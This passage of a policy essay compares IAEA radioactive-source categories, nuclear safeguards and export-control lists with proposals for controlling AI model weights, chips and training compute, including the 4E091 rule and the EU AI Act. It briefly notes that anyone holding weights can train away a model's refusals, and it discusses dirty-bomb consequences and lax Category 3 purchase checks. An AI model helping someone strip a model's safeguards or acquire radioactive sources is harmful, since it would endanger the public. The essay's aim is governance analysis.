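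The IAEA also moves some types of source up a category, whatever their ratio. All decay-heat generators go into Category 1, since they often stand unattended in remote places. Ytterbium-169 sources for industrial radiography go into Category 2, even when their activity alone would put them in Category 3, because radiography has a record of accidental exposures. The NRC does not adjust categories by type of device, so high-dose-rate sources for treating tumours from inside the body are typically in Category 2 under the IAEA's system but Category 3 in the United States.

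### Two sources, two sets of rules

A blood irradiator containing 200 TBq of caesium-137, somewhat less than the 260 TBq that the IAEA gives as typical, has a ratio of 200 ÷ 0.1 = 2,000 and is in Category 1. An industrial source with 0.4 TBq of caesium-137 has a ratio of 4 and is in Category 3. The same activity of cobalt-60 would have a ratio of about 13, enough for Category 2. Cobalt-60 loses half its activity every 5.3 years, so on activity alone the cobalt-60 source would drop to Category 3 in a little over two years.

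The international rules attached to these categories are mostly advice. The guide consists of recommendations, and the IAEA's *Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources*, which covers Categories 1 to 3, is not legally binding. The agency's Board approved the revised Code in September 2003, and more than 130 member states have given it political support, according to the IAEA's *Codes of Conduct* page. Some governments wanted stronger rules. According to the Code's own history, in a copy from Australia's nuclear science organisation ANSTO, a 2001 workshop in Addis Ababa called for making an earlier version legally binding.

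The Code has specific trade provisions for Category 1 and 2 sources. The exporting state should notify the importing state before shipment, and the importing state should consent where appropriate. Before authorising the export, the exporting state should make sure, as far as practicable, that the buyer has permission to hold the source and that the buyer's country has the staff, resources and regulators to manage it. The Code allows for exceptional circumstances. Under the Code, each state should also keep a national register of at least its Category 1 and 2 sources.

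National law makes parts of this compulsory. Under a 2006 order, the UK controls exports of caesium-137 sources of 1.0 TBq or more and cobalt-60 sources of 0.3 TBq or more. These thresholds are ten times the D-values, which is the bottom of Category 2. The blood irradiator therefore needs an export licence. The industrial source needs one only if it contains cobalt, because the caesium version is below the threshold.

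Security rules in the United States have a similar break between Categories 2 and 3. According to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024), a hospital with the irradiator must run background checks on anyone with unescorted access, be able to detect intruders at all times, and report a transfer of the source to a national tracking system by the end of the next business day. A Category 1 shipment needs continuous monitoring on the road.

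The owner of a Category 3 source must lock it in storage, watch it during use, keep an inventory and report any theft. The national tracking system does not record its sale. The seller must check that the buyer holds a licence, but may accept the buyer's written certification instead of asking the regulator. The Washington Times (2024) reported that GAO investigators had used shell companies and fraudulent licences to buy several quantities of Category 3 material.

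### Adding small sources together

Repeated purchases matter because several modest sources can equal a large one. For sources kept close together, the IAEA suggests calculating A/D for each and adding the ratios:

Total A/D = A₁/D₁ + A₂/D₂ + A₃/D₃ + …

Three caesium sources of 0.4 TBq each have a total ratio of 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, which puts the group in Category 2 even though each source alone is in Category 3. The method also works for mixtures. Two of the caesium sources and a cobalt source of 0.09 TBq give 4 + 4 + 3 = 11, which is also Category 2. The NRC's formula for mixed stores of uranium and plutonium uses the same principle, but its weights are based on how useful each material is in a bomb rather than on the injury it could cause.

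Deciding which sources to add together is harder than the arithmetic. The IAEA gives examples, such as sources in the same room, building or storage enclosure, but leaves the decision to the national regulator. In 2019 GAO recommended extra security wherever a single facility holds enough of certain Category 3 sources to reach a Category 1 or 2 total. NRC staff disagreed, according to the NRC's *Response to 2019 GAO Materials Security Audit*.

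### The harm the scale does not count

The main criticism of the scale is that D-values count only radiation injuries, while the larger losses from a dirty bomb would come from evacuation, cleanup and keeping people out of their homes and workplaces. A dirty bomb would probably expose few people to the doses behind the D-values. According to the IAEA's own descriptions, there is little or no risk of immediate health effects beyond a few hundred metres from a dispersed Category 1 source, or beyond a few metres from a Category 3 source.

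The rankings also leave out cancer, whose probability rises with dose. The IAEA justifies this on the grounds that more active sources generally pose a greater cancer risk too. The National Academies found this reasoning incomplete because it overlooks people who are too far away to suffer acute injury but still receive some radiation. They cited the Fukushima accident as evidence that exposures far below the threshold for acute injury can cause serious and lasting social and economic damage.

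GAO has warned for years about the economic damage a dirty bomb could cause. Its 2019 report cited two studies by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, which estimated that a large dirty bomb could cause about $30 billion in damage and 1,500 deaths from the evacuation. A considerably smaller one could still cause $24 billion in damage and 800 deaths. If these estimates are roughly right, a large drop in activity reduces the economic damage by only a fifth, so a scale whose top categories are a hundredfold apart in activity is a poor guide to the cost. The place of release could easily matter more than the category, since contaminating even a small fraction of a square kilometre would be very expensive in a business district.

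FEDagent's *GAO Wants Congress to Force NRC to Act on “Dirty Bomb” Recommendations* describes GAO's example of an accidental leak in 2019 at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, which led to $156 million in damage and affected more than 80 research programmes.

US agencies have drawn different conclusions from this. NNSA and the Department of Homeland Security consider economic damage when they set priorities, and both run programmes that cover Category 3 material. Homeland Security officials consider this material more likely to end up in a dirty bomb than stronger sources, because it is common and less well guarded. It is hard to check how common it is. The NRC has counted Category 3 sources only once, around 2008, and found about 5,200, while a recent estimate put the number in Categories 1 and 2 at 80,000. But about nine-tenths of those 80,000 are cobalt-60, used mainly to sterilise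 medical equipment, so the totals are a poor guide to how many places a thief could try.

The NRC bases its security rules on prompt deaths and acute injuries. Its staff told GAO in 2019 that its recommendations relied on "faulty assumptions" about the risk and consequences of an attack, and ignored other agencies' work to deter an attack or limit the damage. The NRC also considers whether a new measure would interfere with medical treatment or the inspection of bridges and roads, and it takes cost into account if the measure is not essential to security. In 2022 its staff drafted a rule requiring stronger licence checks for Category 3 purchases, but the commissioners could not agree on it. GAO then suggested that Congress consider ordering the NRC to count economic consequences and tighten control of Category 3.

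Two radioactive sources in the same category could cause very different losses. Caesium-137 has the same D-value whether it is a loose chloride powder or the ceramic used in some industrial devices, though the powder would contaminate a city much more readily. The IAEA lets regulators adjust a category for chemical form, but the NRC relies on the activity ratio. The NRC reasonably argues that damage estimates don't account for how likely an attack is, and that security rules burden patients and industry. These points bear on how much protection to require, but they don't address the differences between sources in the same category.

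The IAEA left economic damage out of the ranking because it had no accepted method for comparing such losses between countries. Clean-up costs vary by country, whereas a given dose injures people in the same way everywhere. The National Academies recommended that the categories also account for cancer risk and economic and social effects. IAEA officials told the Academies in 2020 that the agency had no plans to re-evaluate the system.

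Replacing some sources can reduce the danger even if this dispute remains unsettled. The National Academies favour eliminating caesium chloride from commercial use. Congress has set NNSA a goal of ending US use of caesium blood irradiators by 2027, and the agency helps hospitals pay for replacements that contain no radioactive material.

### Harm and closeness to a weapon

The source categories rank items by A/D, a measure of the harm an item could do as it is if someone mishandled or dispersed it, while the safeguards categories rank materials by how much work it would take to make a nuclear bomb from them. The blood irradiator could kill a person within an hour, but it doesn't bring a state any closer to a nuclear weapon.

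Plutonium ranks very differently by risk of injury than by usefulness for weapons. Eight kilograms, the IAEA's significant quantity, would have an activity of about 18 TBq if it were all plutonium-239. The guide excludes nuclear material, but it lists a D-value of 0.06 TBq for small neutron sources that contain this isotope. Dividing the activity by that D-value gives a ratio of about 300, so a scale based on injury would put roughly enough plutonium for a bomb in Category 2, below the blood irradiator. By contrast, plutonium that is at least 80% plutonium-238 is not direct-use material under safeguards, but a generator that runs on it belongs in Category 1.

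A classification of AI models faces the same choice. A model that can break into a hospital's network by itself resembles the caesium source, because the harm comes from using the item as it is. A model that helps a chemist make a nerve agent is closer to enriched uranium, because its danger depends on how much of the remaining work it saves and on what else the chemist has. A single scale could easily rank one of these models correctly and the other incorrectly. Grading by harm also requires deciding which harms count. A threshold based only on deaths would miss a cyberattack that killed nobody but cost billions.

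## Whether model weights resemble material, equipment or secret knowledge

Nuclear material, equipment and secrets come under different rules. Inspectors account for plutonium by the kilogram, licensing officials decide who may buy centrifuge parts, and secrecy laws cover bomb designs. A government that wants to borrow from these rules for AI has to decide whether model weights are most like material, equipment or secrets.

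Company executives already make such comparisons, usually loosely. According to Minval Politika's Russian translation of a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic has likened the most powerful models to nuclear material that could be turned into weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI often cites the IAEA when asked how to regulate AI. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She concluded that the comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ, partly because it helps identify nuclear policies that would fail for AI.

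### Weights as fissile material

In *Safety is not Enough*, Argüello (2025) argues for treating weights much like plutonium or enriched uranium. Argüello, who chairs NPSGlobal, a non-proliferation foundation in Buenos Aires, points out that bomb blueprints have existed for decades and that access to enough material for the core is what matters. In her view, weights are the "fissile core" of AI because they concentrate the results of all the data and computing used in training.

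The argument rests on four premises, some of them unstated. Weights are very expensive to produce. They are the concentrated source of the danger, since papers on how to build a model are little use to anyone who cannot afford to train one. Few organisations can make weights, and those organisations can guard them. If all four premises hold, a government can control the danger by controlling a few storage sites, as it does with separated plutonium.

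There is decent evidence for the premises about cost and producers, at least for the strongest models. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected the largest training runs to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars, more than any university, start-up or open-source group could afford. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's large AI chip clusters, and China about 15%.

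The premise about keeping weights under guard is the weakest, because copying a file leaves the original intact. To find missing nuclear material, inspectors compare what a plant should have with what is there:

Missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 15 kg should have 105 kg. If inspectors find only 97 kg, 8 kg is missing, which is one significant quantity. If a developer has three copies of a model and an intruder makes a fourth, the developer still has three, so the same calculation shows nothing missing, however many times the model is stolen. Evidence of the theft has to come from elsewhere, such as network logs.

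Weights also have no fixed dangerous amount. The significant quantity is a sensible unit for plutonium because small lots add up, so eight thefts of 1 kg are as serious as one theft of 8 kg. A second copy of a model adds no new capability, although someone with enough hardware can get more work done by running many copies at once. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that even one crude bomb transforms a state's position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance. It allows that a breakthrough to superintelligence might give its owner a lasting advantage of the nuclear kind. If value does rise gradually, any line between sensitive and ordinary weights will be partly arbitrary, although the 20% line for uranium has drawn the same complaint and is still used.

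The small number of producers may not last either. A state that wants to match another's plutonium still needs a reactor and a reprocessing plant, as it did in 1960. By contrast, *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a proposal for graded release of open-weight models, estimates that these models take only a few months to catch up with closed ones. The cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, also fell more than 280-fold in about two years, according to a Stanford University finding that Gomes cites. Guarding a particular model therefore delays the spread of its abilities but can't keep them scarce for good. The delay may still be useful, for example if software companies use it to repair flaws that the model could find.

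Distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) weakens the premise about cost. A rival who can only send questions to a closed model may still reproduce part of its ability for much less than the original developer spent. By contrast, a nuclear power station's customers can't make plutonium from the electricity they buy.

The nuclear comparison also does not cover deliberate publication. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to "the public release of a generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability". Hatz reports that researchers who favour controlling AI chips as governments control uranium also see no direct nuclear parallel to publishing trained weights, and warn that it could undermine hardware controls.

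Model weights may resemble uranium in how early most of the work is done. Most of the enrichment work for a bomb is complete by the time uranium reaches the level of ordinary reactor fuel. Similarly, general training may account for most of the cost of a dangerous model, with comparatively little fine-tuning needed to adapt it to a harmful task. If so, a rule that covered only the finished, specialised model would apply after most of the money had been spent.

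Argüello anticipates several of these objections. She writes that weights are "non-scarce and trivially copyable", warns against "analogical overreach", and does not want to copy nuclear safeguards, which she says favoured some powers over others. Her advice to guard the source of the danger instead of giving it away still makes sense for a closed model that only its developer holds. But a government that followed it could not verify that no other copies existed, which is much of the purpose of safeguards.

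### Weights as equipment

The Non-Proliferation Treaty covers equipment as well as material. Under Article III, parties may not supply a state without nuclear weapons with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material, unless that material is under safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's Trigger List specifies this equipment. Whether an item qualifies depends on what its maker built it for. A centrifuge rotor qualifies, but an ordinary office computer in an enrichment plant doesn't, even if the plant could not run without it.

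A test of purpose misses many industrial goods that a weapons programme can use. The group added its dual-use list in 1992, after the discovery that Iraq had bought such goods for a secret nuclear programme. This list relies heavily on technical parameters, as its entry for frequency changers shows. These devices control the speed of electric motors, including those in fast machine tools and enrichment centrifuges. A frequency changer is on the list if it has a multiphase output of at least 40 volt-amperes, operates at 600 hertz or more, and controls the frequency to better than 0.2%. If the maker designed it specifically for centrifuge motors, it belongs on the Trigger List instead, and the buyer faces stricter conditions.

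Most general-purpose language models would not meet the "especially designed or prepared" test, because their developers build them for office work, programming and conversation. The test might therefore cover a small, weak model trained specifically to design toxins but not a much more capable general-purpose one.

The dual-use list is a better match, since it exists for products with ordinary uses. The group has controlled some general-purpose machine tools for decades, which weakens one of AI Frontiers' objections to the nuclear comparison, that AI is a general-purpose technology. The main difficulty is finding a measurable parameter to base controls on. An engineer can measure a frequency changer's output on a test bench, and the result relates directly to whether the device can drive a centrifuge, but no measurement of a weights file relates as directly to what the model could help someone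 do.

The entry on frequency changers also closely parallels a problem with models. Some of these devices can run faster than 600 hertz, but their makers sell them with software that prevents it. The group's list covers software and digital keys that unlock the higher performance. A model's refusals may likewise conceal dangerous abilities, and regulators could reasonably judge the model by what it can do without them. They would gain less by controlling the means of removing refusals, because anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away without a key from the developer.

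Chips fit the equipment category much better than weights do. They are physical objects with serial numbers and measurable performance, and export lists already set limits on that performance. Their role is also similar to that of centrifuges, because a developer uses them to make the sensitive product without using them up. Total output depends in both cases on the number of machines, the speed of each and the time they run:

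Enrichment work = centrifuges × work per centrifuge per year × years

Training compute = chips × operations per chip per second × seconds

A thousand centrifuges that each do 5 separative work units a year take a year to do 5,000 units. Belfield puts the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10,000 chips can do this in about 58 days and 5,000 chips in about 116. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has and how fast they are can estimate how long a given training run would take there, much as inspectors estimate how long enrichment would take at a centrifuge plant.

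The supply of chips is also easier to control than that of most nuclear equipment. Belfield notes that each good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. AI Frontiers also describes production as concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands.

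AI Frontiers, however, doubts that chip controls are enough. Smugglers have moved advanced chips into China on a large scale, Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Gomes describes an American case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. These weaknesses would make chip controls imperfect, but nuclear export controls have also let some goods through.

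A more basic limitation is that controls on chips don't restrict where the weights go. Someone has to carry enriched uranium from the plant to wherever a state wants to use it. A cluster of 10,000 chips is conspicuous, but anyone with a fast connection can send the resulting weights abroad. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it did. Chip controls can therefore slow the training of new models, but they have much less effect on who uses an existing one.

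### Weights as secret knowledge

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or its use in producing energy, except what the government has declassified. Most government secrets become classified when an official decides to classify them, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment anyone creates it, however they arrived at it, under what lawyers call the "born secret" doctrine.

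In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Zhang and Henderson consider how the "born secret" doctrine might apply to AI. Anyone who communicates Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure it, can face a fine or prison. The government can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to break the law.

It did so in 1979. Howard Morland, a writer for *The Progressive* magazine, had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and written an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no access to classified documents. The government conceded that much of the information was public, but argued that the article was dangerous because it presented "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Judge Robert Warren reluctantly issued a preliminary injunction against publication.

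The case ended without a ruling on whether the doctrine is constitutional. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter containing similar information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* printed the article that November, so the injunction failed to keep the information secret. The injunction is also weak legal authority because it was a single trial judge's temporary order.

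The Nuclear Suppliers Group's international export guidelines take a different approach to public information. They cover technology, such as designs and manuals, as well as goods, but exempt basic scientific research and anything in the public domain, meaning technology or software that people can obtain and pass on without restriction. Requiring an export licence for a textbook would not keep its contents from a buyer who could find the same book in a library. The exemption raises the question of how export law should treat weights that a developer has published.

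The exemption is based on the assumption that combining public facts takes skill and a lot of work. Morland needed many interviews. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a physics undergraduate at Princeton, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and Zhang and Henderson report that the government classified his work. A language model could make combining such facts much easier. Its training data might contain thousands of separate, lawful facts about metallurgy, explosives and neutron physics, but no bomb design. If a user's questions led the model to combine those facts into a workable design, the answer could be Restricted Data under the born-secret doctrine, even though nobody had put the secret into the model.

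Zhang and Henderson think the consequences depend on whether the model is closed. The developer of a closed model can filter its answers, so only an answer that contained a secret would be Restricted Data. Filtering is extremely difficult with an open-weight model, so the weights themselves might be born secret if people could retrieve nuclear information from them. They suggest that only the weights responsible might be born secret, but developers have no reliable way to find and remove only those.

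Being able to work out a secret is probably not the same as containing it. A physics graduate could work out parts of a bomb design, but the law does not treat the graduate as a classified document. AI Frontiers similarly notes that more physics PhDs also make it easier for a country to acquire weapons, yet nobody regulates advanced degrees like weapons. But graduates can't be copied and can refuse to help. Zhang and Henderson themselves consider systems that do research autonomously a harder case. If such a system reached a secret only after running simulations and searching the literature, the secret would be in its results, and the weights alone might not yield it.

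The doctrine could also discourage developers from publishing test results. Zhang and Henderson believe Judge Warren inferred from the danger of the information itself that the publisher had reason to expect harm. A court could draw that inference even more easily about a developer that had publicly warned about its model's nuclear abilities. Testing is also hard for people without security clearance, because they can't know which answers are accurate or still secret. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and offer a formal testing process, because private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies but not for smaller ones.

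Even if courts accepted all of this, the doctrine would cover only a small part of the problem, because the United States has no born-secret rule for chemical weapons, pathogens or computer attacks. Weights also differ from ordinary knowledge, since a person has to read and understand a blueprint before acting on it, while a model can carry out some of the work itself. Zhang and Henderson ask whether restricting information is the right tool, given that Morland and Phillips worked out bomb designs without AI. They suggest that governments might do better to focus on the later steps towards a weapon.

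### Proposals for an IAEA or a non-proliferation treaty for AI

The most developed proposals for international control start from chips and training runs. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that, like the IAEA, would set standards, monitor compliance and help spread the technology's benefits. It would grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models. The agency would begin by checking that companies had published the safety policies they promised, and could later inspect data centres.

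He would support the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation of the largest training runs. The agreement would start with a registry that gave each chip a unique identity, then add random audits, and then security features on the chips themselves. Access to chips would be the reward for joining, much as access to civil nuclear technology was for many members of the treaty.

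Belfield answers the common objection that AI is only software by distinguishing the model from its training. He accepts that a trained model is intangible, but points out that training takes expensive equipment and a great deal of electricity, both of which inspectors can monitor. This reply is convincing as long as dangerous models require enormous training runs. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made large concentrations of chips unnecessary.

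Other objections are political. Hatz found that most analyses of an IAEA for AI stress its limits. These include the IAEA's own trouble enforcing its rules, the speed of AI development, the leading role of private companies, and the lack of a shared fear like that of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. She also recounts the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. One study she reviews attributes the Soviet rejection to suspicion that the plan would preserve American dominance. China could have the same suspicion about a chip agreement led by the states that already control the supply.

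The nuclear record is also less impressive than admirers of the IAEA sometimes suggest. The essay that Minval Politika translated attributes many of the successes to superpower pressure or cost. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland found theirs too expensive. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined enough to build weapons anyway. An AI agency would probably also depend on great-power support.

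Gomes also wants an international body somewhat like the IAEA, but for a different reason. He argues that restricting open weights without offering a supervised alternative pushes users towards foreign providers and informal channels where nobody can monitor them. He would leave weights widely available and put the controls in the hardware, for example through chips that can prove what kind of work they are doing. The proposal would take years to have much effect because the chips already in use lack these features. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, treat domestic regulation as a harder and more urgent task than any international framework.

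Pan and Cheng (2025) reject safeguards as a sufficient model in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, an *Arms Control Today* article written soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheap open-weight model. They argue that once users can run such models on their own hardware, nobody can detect misuse, enforce protections or verify what the model is for. They also note that the IAEA has no mandate to monitor AI models and can't update its guidance as fast as the technology changes.

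Pan and Cheng propose to treat AI's contribution to the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as an externality, a cost that falls on people who neither make nor buy the product. Factory pollution is the standard example, and a tax can make the factory pay for the damage. They suggest a global tax on AI developers and users that would rise with a model's assessed contribution to that risk. A developer could lower its tax by building in protections, restricting access, or funding work against proliferation. Governments could offer tax credits and easier access to chips to a club of responsible companies, and impose export controls or tariffs on those outside it.

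Unlike a control list, a tax can rise gradually with risk, so a small difference between two models does not put them under completely different rules. It also applies directly to private companies, which do most AI development. But a carbon tax works because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, and officials can estimate how much is emitted. Pan and Cheng admit that nobody fully understands the security effects of AI models and that these effects may be hard to measure exactly. The tax office would therefore need the same assessment of dangerous abilities as a licensing office. And if a published model helped someone build a weapon, the tax already paid would do little to limit the harm.

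### Which nuclear practices transfer

The graded categories that governments use for nuclear material transfer fairly easily to model weights, since a developer can guard its most dangerous weights more heavily than the rest. *Beyond the Binary* applies the same idea to publication, using demonstrated safety and the context of use to decide how open a model should be. Grading is only as good as the property used to assign the grades, though. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay on what AI can learn from nuclear verification, Panda (2026) describes definitions and mechanics as "really annoying (and critical)". He advises starting the technical work now, even if a political agreement seems unlikely.

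An AI list could also be revised periodically, as nuclear control lists are, but the revisions would have to be much faster. The Nuclear Suppliers Group finished a three-year review of both its lists in 2013. In that time, open-weight models could overtake the closed models that an AI list had singled out. A technical body would need to update the list frequently, and each entry would probably need an expiry date so that officials had to justify renewing it.

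Checks on end users work for closed models and chips because both have identifiable customers. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, the buyer of a dual-use item should state where and how it will be used, and give an assurance that neither the item nor any replica of it will contribute to a nuclear explosive. An assurance that covers replicas would suit a contract that gives a partner a copy of a closed model's weights. It can't work for a public download, where there may be no named buyer to give it.

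Material accountancy doesn't work for weights, although a simpler form of it could work for chips. With a registry like Belfield's, an auditor who counted 9,600 chips in a data centre registered as having 10,000 would know that 400 were missing. The auditor would need usage records to learn what the other 9,600 had been doing, and even complete training records would not show who had copies of the resulting model.

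## Classifying models by training compute and size

Any control list for AI models needs a control parameter, and American and European regulators first chose training compute. They used it as a proxy for capability because developers can count it before releasing a model and because models trained with more compute have usually been more capable.

### How to count the operations

A developer can work out training compute from the hardware. The chips that AI companies bought in large numbers in 2023 and 2024 can each do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. They spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so a large training run may achieve only 40% of that speed. If 16,000 of these chips run for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the total is:

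16,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ operations

At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this run would cost about $69 million. Few organisations could spend that much by accident or without their accountants noticing.

Analysts can also estimate training compute from a model's number of weights and the amount of text it was trained on. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. With 405 billion weights, that gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is the figure Meta published.

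The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) makes the most detailed official argument for classifying models by compute. The bureau, which runs US controls on dual-use exports, called compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance. It noted that developers fix a compute budget at the start of training. Experts disagreed about whether to spend that budget on more weights or more data, but generally agreed that more compute makes a model of a given design perform better. The bureau promised to consider better measures if they appeared.

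Training compute can't be measured from a model's finished weights the way an inspector can measure uranium enrichment from a sample. An official with an unfamiliar weights file could count the weights but would need the developer's logs, or a good guess about the training data, to work out the compute. Outside estimates are also rough. In the example above, an analyst who knew the number of chips and days but not how efficiently the chips ran might assume an efficiency anywhere from 30% to 50%, which gives a range of 3.7 to 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

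### The 2023 order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" into US policy. The definition was mostly about dangerous capabilities. It covered models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of weights and a wide range of uses, that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. One example was substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Models counted even if their developers had added protections against such uses.

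Officials could not apply this definition without testing each model, so the order set interim compute thresholds until the Commerce Department wrote technical conditions. Companies had to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The reports covered training plans, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. The order did not require a licence to release or export anything. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

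### Export control number 4E091

A week before that, the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule had created the first US export control written specifically for model weights. US export law gives each type of controlled item a classification number, and the number for these weights was 4E091. It covered the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Fine-tuning and other later training counted towards the total, but collecting and curating the training data did not.

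The rule required a licence to send such weights to any country. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could use an exception if they met security conditions. For most other destinations, officials would start from a presumption of denial, because a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything the model could do.

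The bureau chose 10²⁶ partly for practical reasons. Developers had already stored weaker models in many countries, and foreign companies made their own, so requiring licences for those models would have achieved little. Government experts also predicted that the next generation, at about 10²⁶, would make dangerous activities significantly easier. Like the 20% line for uranium, the threshold combined a technical judgement with what officials thought they could administer.

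Three exclusions narrowed the control considerably. One exempted published weights, regardless of training compute. The bureau knew of no open-weight model above 10²⁶ at the time, and concluded that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for now. A company that could not get a licence to send its weights to a foreign partner could therefore have escaped the control by publishing them.

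Closed models were also exempt if they were trained with less compute than it would take to match the best published model on a combination of widely used benchmarks. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a stronger one was free to download. The threshold could therefore rise but never fall below 10²⁶ operations. A foreign laboratory could raise the American threshold by publishing a strong enough model. If matching that model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ would need no licence.

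The remaining exclusion covered people who trained published models further. They could use up to 2 × 10²⁵ additional operations, or 25% of the compute needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. If matching that model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the allowance would be 5 × 10²⁵, as much as the whole 90-day run in the earlier example.

These exclusions made 4E091 more complicated than a plain compute threshold. To know whether a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations was exempt, an exporter needed to know how capable the best published model was and how much compute it would take to match it. That amount depends on the training methods assumed, since better methods need less compute. Exporters could classify their own models using official guidance or ask the bureau to do it.

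### How 4E091 ended

Companies were due to start complying in May 2025. That month, after protests from industry and US allies, the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the text unchanged. In May 2026, the GAO concluded that the announcement was itself a rule, which the bureau should have submitted to Congress. National Law Review pointed out in July 2026 that the control on weights was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and that the government could revive it without notice or public comment.

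An interim final rule about foreign companies' remote use of advanced chips formally removed 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule was published in the Federal Register and took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that it deleted the companion provision for weights produced abroad, which had extended US jurisdiction to models trained on chips that US export law covers. The control had been in the regulations for 22 months without being enforced, so it provides almost no evidence about how licensing weights would work.

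The November rule still uses a compute threshold, but for data centres. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre, or a linked group of them, that provides more than 12 million units of Total Processing Performance to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. Total Processing Performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so the limit equals 750 such chips. Running at 40% of that speed, they would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, although a company could get there sooner by renting from several unconnected data centres at once.

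### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities when its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. GPT-4 would have exceeded the EU threshold in 2023, based on Belfield's estimate that its training used 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

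A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can then argue that its model exceptionally does not pose systemic risks, despite the compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific advisers. The criteria for designation include:

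- the number of weights, the amount and quality of training data, and training compute;
- the types of input and output, such as text or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks, the model's autonomy and its access to tools;
- its reach in the EU, which the Act presumes to be high once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users.

The Commission can update the thresholds without a new Act. Developers of models with systemic risk must reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against theft and test them, including with simulated attacks.

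Open models get less relief from the AI Act than they did from 4E091. A developer that publishes its weights, architecture and information on use under a free and open-source licence can skip some of the documentation that the Act requires of other developers. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, is presumed to have systemic risk even though anyone can download it. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, those who modify someone else's model take on a developer's duties, as a rule of thumb, if their additional training uses more than a third of the original compute. For the Llama model that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs.

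California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning.

| Measure | Compute threshold | Main consequence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | Reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
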